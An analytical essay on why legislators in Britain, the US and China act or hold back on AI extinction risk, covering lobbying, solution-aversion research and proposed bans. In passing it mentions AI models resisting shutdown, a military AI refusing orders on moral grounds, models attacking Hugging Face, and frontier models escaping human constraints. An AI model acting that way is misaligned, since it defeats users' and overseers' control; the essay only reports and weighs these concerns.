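Members of parliament can do more than voters to prevent AI from causing human extinction, because they can propose laws. Those who do nothing may have misjudged the danger, perhaps because of bias. They may also believe in the danger but keep quiet because speaking up would lose them votes or donations, or they may think the proposed laws would do more harm than good. Neither of these last two reasons requires an error in reasoning.

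### What lawmakers know about AI

The most detailed account of what legislators say in private comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones".

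Few of the objections she reports resemble those of Thorstad or Narayanan. Some parliamentarians suspected technology executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. One said that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Others doubted that governments could manage AI when they hadn't even removed videos of suicides from the internet. Some people assumed that a machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. A short conversation can correct that mistake, but doubt about what governments can do is a political judgement that may be right.

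ControlAI then asked the parliamentarians to support a public statement, and one in three did. The statement repeats the experts' 2023 warning about extinction, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Staffers and MPs who saw it in advance had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

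If a 45-minute meeting can do this, some lawmakers probably held back because nobody had explained the subject to them. But this is a campaigner's account of her own work, and lawmakers who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the message than others. Forty-two percent of her 140 introductory briefings were with MPs or their staff, so she reached at most about 59 of the 650 MPs.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the success rate leaves out politicians who signed without a meeting or before it began. That is the right way to count, but some of the politicians included might have signed without a meeting too. ControlAI could find out by briefing a random half of the next 100 lawmakers who agree to meet immediately and the rest three months later, then comparing how many in each half sign in the meantime.

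The two-thirds who didn't sign may have found the argument weak, disliked the proposed regulation, or agreed with everything but worried about how signing would look. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so their praise doesn't show which reason applied.

Surveys of politicians have mostly asked about things other than extinction from AI. In *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*, Carter reports a YouGov survey of more than 100 MPs in which 67 percent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a consultancy's report on British opinion, found that politicians worried more about safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control than about jobs, but an MP could be very worried about fraud without ever having thought about extinction.

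American legislators have a similar mixture of worries. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's discussion in April. One member feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses. A third worried that a military AI system might block lethal action on moral grounds. The third worry is about alignment, since the system would be disobeying its users, but it is far from Bengio's fear of losing control altogether.

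Some senators recall in an AI policy roadmap, published by Sen. Schumer's office, that they recognised a possible doomsday threat early in the Congress of 2023 and 2024. So ignorance can't explain why they haven't done more.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Solution aversion is a form of motivated reasoning in which people tend to doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. It might explain why a politician who hates regulation finds the case for AI risk unconvincing.

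*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of this effect. Duke University's press release, *Denying problems when we don't like the political solutions* (2014), describes one in which Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then evaluated a policy. Among Republicans, 22 percent believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

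Liberals reacted similarly when the proposed answer to violent break-ins was looser gun laws, and supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If each group had about 30 Republicans, the true difference between the groups could plausibly be anything from 10 to 56 percentage points. There is also a less damning explanation, which is that a Republican who sees a carbon tax attached to a forecast may suspect that a political opponent wrote the forecast and therefore trust it less.

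Later research supports the general idea. In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) ran four experiments on how much attention people think an issue deserves. Liberals and conservatives began to disagree about previously nonpartisan issues once the researchers paired those issues with an ideological remedy. Some of this disagreement came from solution attraction, in which people exaggerate a problem because they like the remedy. However, Campbell and Kay also worked on the earlier paper, so a replication by other researchers would be more convincing.

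Studies outside the laboratory have trouble separating cause from effect. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Republicans who believed more strongly in climate change also supported climate policy more. Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that disliking the policy might have weakened the belief, or that doubting the problem might have weakened support for the policy.

The 33-point difference also looks suspiciously large compared with the effects of highly cited climate messages, so the true effect may be smaller. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first retested three highly cited ways of persuading people about climate change and found limited evidence that they worked. They then tested the ten most cited on 13,544 Americans. Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About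 Climate Change Across Political Divides* that even the most influential message moved beliefs by only a few percentage points, and none made people more likely to say they would donate.

Nobody seems to have published a test of solution aversion on AI, though one would be easy to run. Participants could all read the same report of a model resisting shutdown, followed by one randomly assigned remedy, such as a ban on superintelligence, tax credits for safety research or a military programme to monitor AI companies. They would then estimate the risk of losing control. If solution aversion matters, people who oppose regulation should give lower estimates after reading about the ban. People who already want to restrain technology companies might give higher ones, which would be a bias towards alarm.

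State legislatures provide some indirect evidence. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 legislators and a study of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI bills often won support from both parties, partly because neither party was yet identified with the issue. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised and lawmakers moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Solution aversion would predict this, but so would ordinary disagreement over the stronger measures among people who agree about the problem. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and only about 2 percent of invited legislators took part.

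Policymakers may be biased against AI as well as for it. Perault and Woods (2024) cite research that found people are biased against algorithms, and warn that this bias could also distort AI policy.

### What politicians stand to gain or lose

Members of the House of Representatives face an election every two years. Suppose a law would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years from 5 percent to 4 percent, with the benefit spread evenly over that time. It would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe during any one term, and if it did, nobody would know. But if the law drove away a local employer, voters would notice at once. A politician could believe these numbers, think the law well worth having, and still see no electoral advantage in voting for it.

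Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so politicians have little reason to take that risk. Protests have also been small. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that about 300 people joined a February 2026 march in London that PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

MPs also have little time. They typically have three to five staff each, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A local bus shortage is a smaller problem, but an MP knows whom to call about it.

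Fear of looking foolish seems to have mattered in Britain, at least at first. The first ten or so supporters of ControlAI's statement were the hardest to find, because they had no colleagues to point to. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing other members, and the campaign spread more easily. García Martínez thinks deepfakes and the speed of AI progress also helped. If many later supporters were mainly following trusted colleagues, 100 signatures represent fewer than 100 independent judgements. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 London politicians had formally recognised AI as a national and global security threat.

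A government can also hold back without denying anything. An official answer in the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), was that the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it are both still debated. This is accurate, but it also suits ministers who would rather not legislate.

Technology companies have far more money for lobbying than the people who warn about AI. García Martínez reports that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, more than one for every two members of Congress. She adds that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two super PACs (funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) to unseat politicians they considered unsupportive of AI. By comparison, ControlAI had only about three staff working directly on the British Parliament.

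Those figures don't show how many votes the money changes. Amazon's lobbyists also deal with taxes, deliveries and labour law, and donors usually support politicians who already agree with them. A legislator changing position after a super PAC began spending in a neighbouring district would be better evidence.

Politicians can openly cite rivalry with China as a reason to hold back. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* mentions industry warnings that safety rules could put the United States at a disadvantage. A senator who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent could sincerely vote against a pause at home if she expected Chinese companies to take the lead and be no more careful. Her vote would then depend on whether each country could check that the other was keeping to an agreement, and evidence about model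 behaviour wouldn't settle that.

If fear of voters and donors keeps politicians quiet, they should speak more freely once they no longer need either. Researchers could compare what members of Congress say about AI before and after they announce their retirement. Britain offers another comparison, because members of the House of Lords never face an election. ControlAI could publish the share of peers and the share of MPs who signed after a briefing. A much higher share among peers would suggest that elections discourage MPs, although peers are also older and have more time to study the subject.

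### Trump's dismissal and the White House accord

Three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, reporters asked President Trump whether he was concerned about extinction. According to SmarterArticles, he said he wasn't and that he worried about what would happen if the United States didn't "win AI". Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things he said wouldn't happen, and soon called the fear of extinction a hoax.

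On 29 September, however, he and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Solution aversion would fit this sequence, since he denied the danger when the proposed remedy was a slowdown and accepted precautions that let the companies continue. But he also gave a policy reason, the race with China, and someone who thinks extinction is impossible might still want auditors to look for security flaws. Political interest fits too, because a voluntary accord lets a politician respond to public worry without offending the industry. Normalcy bias fits less well, because he expected a very bad outcome from losing the race.

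Internal records could eventually distinguish between these explanations. If the president's advisers took loss of control seriously in private while he called it a hoax in public, interest would be the more likely explanation. If they discussed it and consistently judged it less dangerous than falling behind China, the disagreement would be about policy. Solution aversion would be more plausible if their estimates of the danger fell whenever someone proposed strict regulation.

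Party loyalty can't be the only explanation, because a prominent Republican reacted differently to AI's failures. IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about its models' attack on Hugging Face and called the company's conduct "reckless". But he was responding to an incident that had already happened, and a politician can demand answers about that without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

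### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI. This was five days before Coxon resigned, so they weren't simply reacting to the headlines. They formally presented the bill on 23 September, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. In Common Dreams, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for milder measures, namely mandatory safeguards and thorough testing.

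Sanders has criticised large corporations throughout his career, so a remedy that restrains several of them would suit him regardless of how serious the risk is. He may therefore accept the warnings because he likes the remedy, which would be solution attraction. It is just as possible that he finds the warnings convincing and prefers the remedy that fits his politics, as most politicians would. Seeing whether he would support an effective safety measure he disliked, such as public money for the companies' own safety research, would help distinguish these explanations.

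Politicians also risk less by proposing a ban than by passing one. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. A sponsor who knows a bill will fail gets the publicity without having to defend its consequences. Sponsors who want a result should be willing to trade parts of a bill for votes. A cross-party group of MPs may have had this in mind in March 2026, when they proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill instead.

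### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a law for frontier AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

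Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Strict rules can serve large companies even when they look like a burden. If testing costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue spends half. The start-up may then give up, leaving the large company with fewer competitors.

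Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier companies, which weakens this objection for small firms, though the plan could still help today's leaders against a rival that is about to catch up. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still protect the public, so Sacks's charge isn't a reason to think the danger is small. Sacks also has a political interest in defending an administration that prefers voluntary commitments.

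Both men's positions would be easier to judge if somebody offered them a version of the rules that went against their apparent interests. Amodei could be asked to accept a rule that restricted only the company with the strongest model, in a month when that company was Anthropic. Sacks could be offered the same tests with a complete exemption for start-ups and an inspector chosen by the administration. If he still refused, he would probably be objecting to regulation itself, or to the idea that the danger is real, rather than to regulatory capture.

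### The warning in *Qiushi*

*Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay in November 2026 called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

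The essay is some evidence against the claim that China would never slow down, because at least some people with access to the Party's main journal see a reason to. But a country that is behind in computing power would also benefit if its warnings persuaded the leading country to pause. A ruling party that depends on control also has reason to fear a technology it might not be able to control, so its concern could be both self-interested and sincere.

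The Party gives up very little by publishing an essay. Limiting China's own leading laboratories would be a bigger sacrifice, and letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would be bigger still. An American offer of mutual inspection would therefore test both governments. If China refused, politicians in Washington who distrust it would have better grounds for their position, and if it accepted, they would need another reason to oppose a slowdown.
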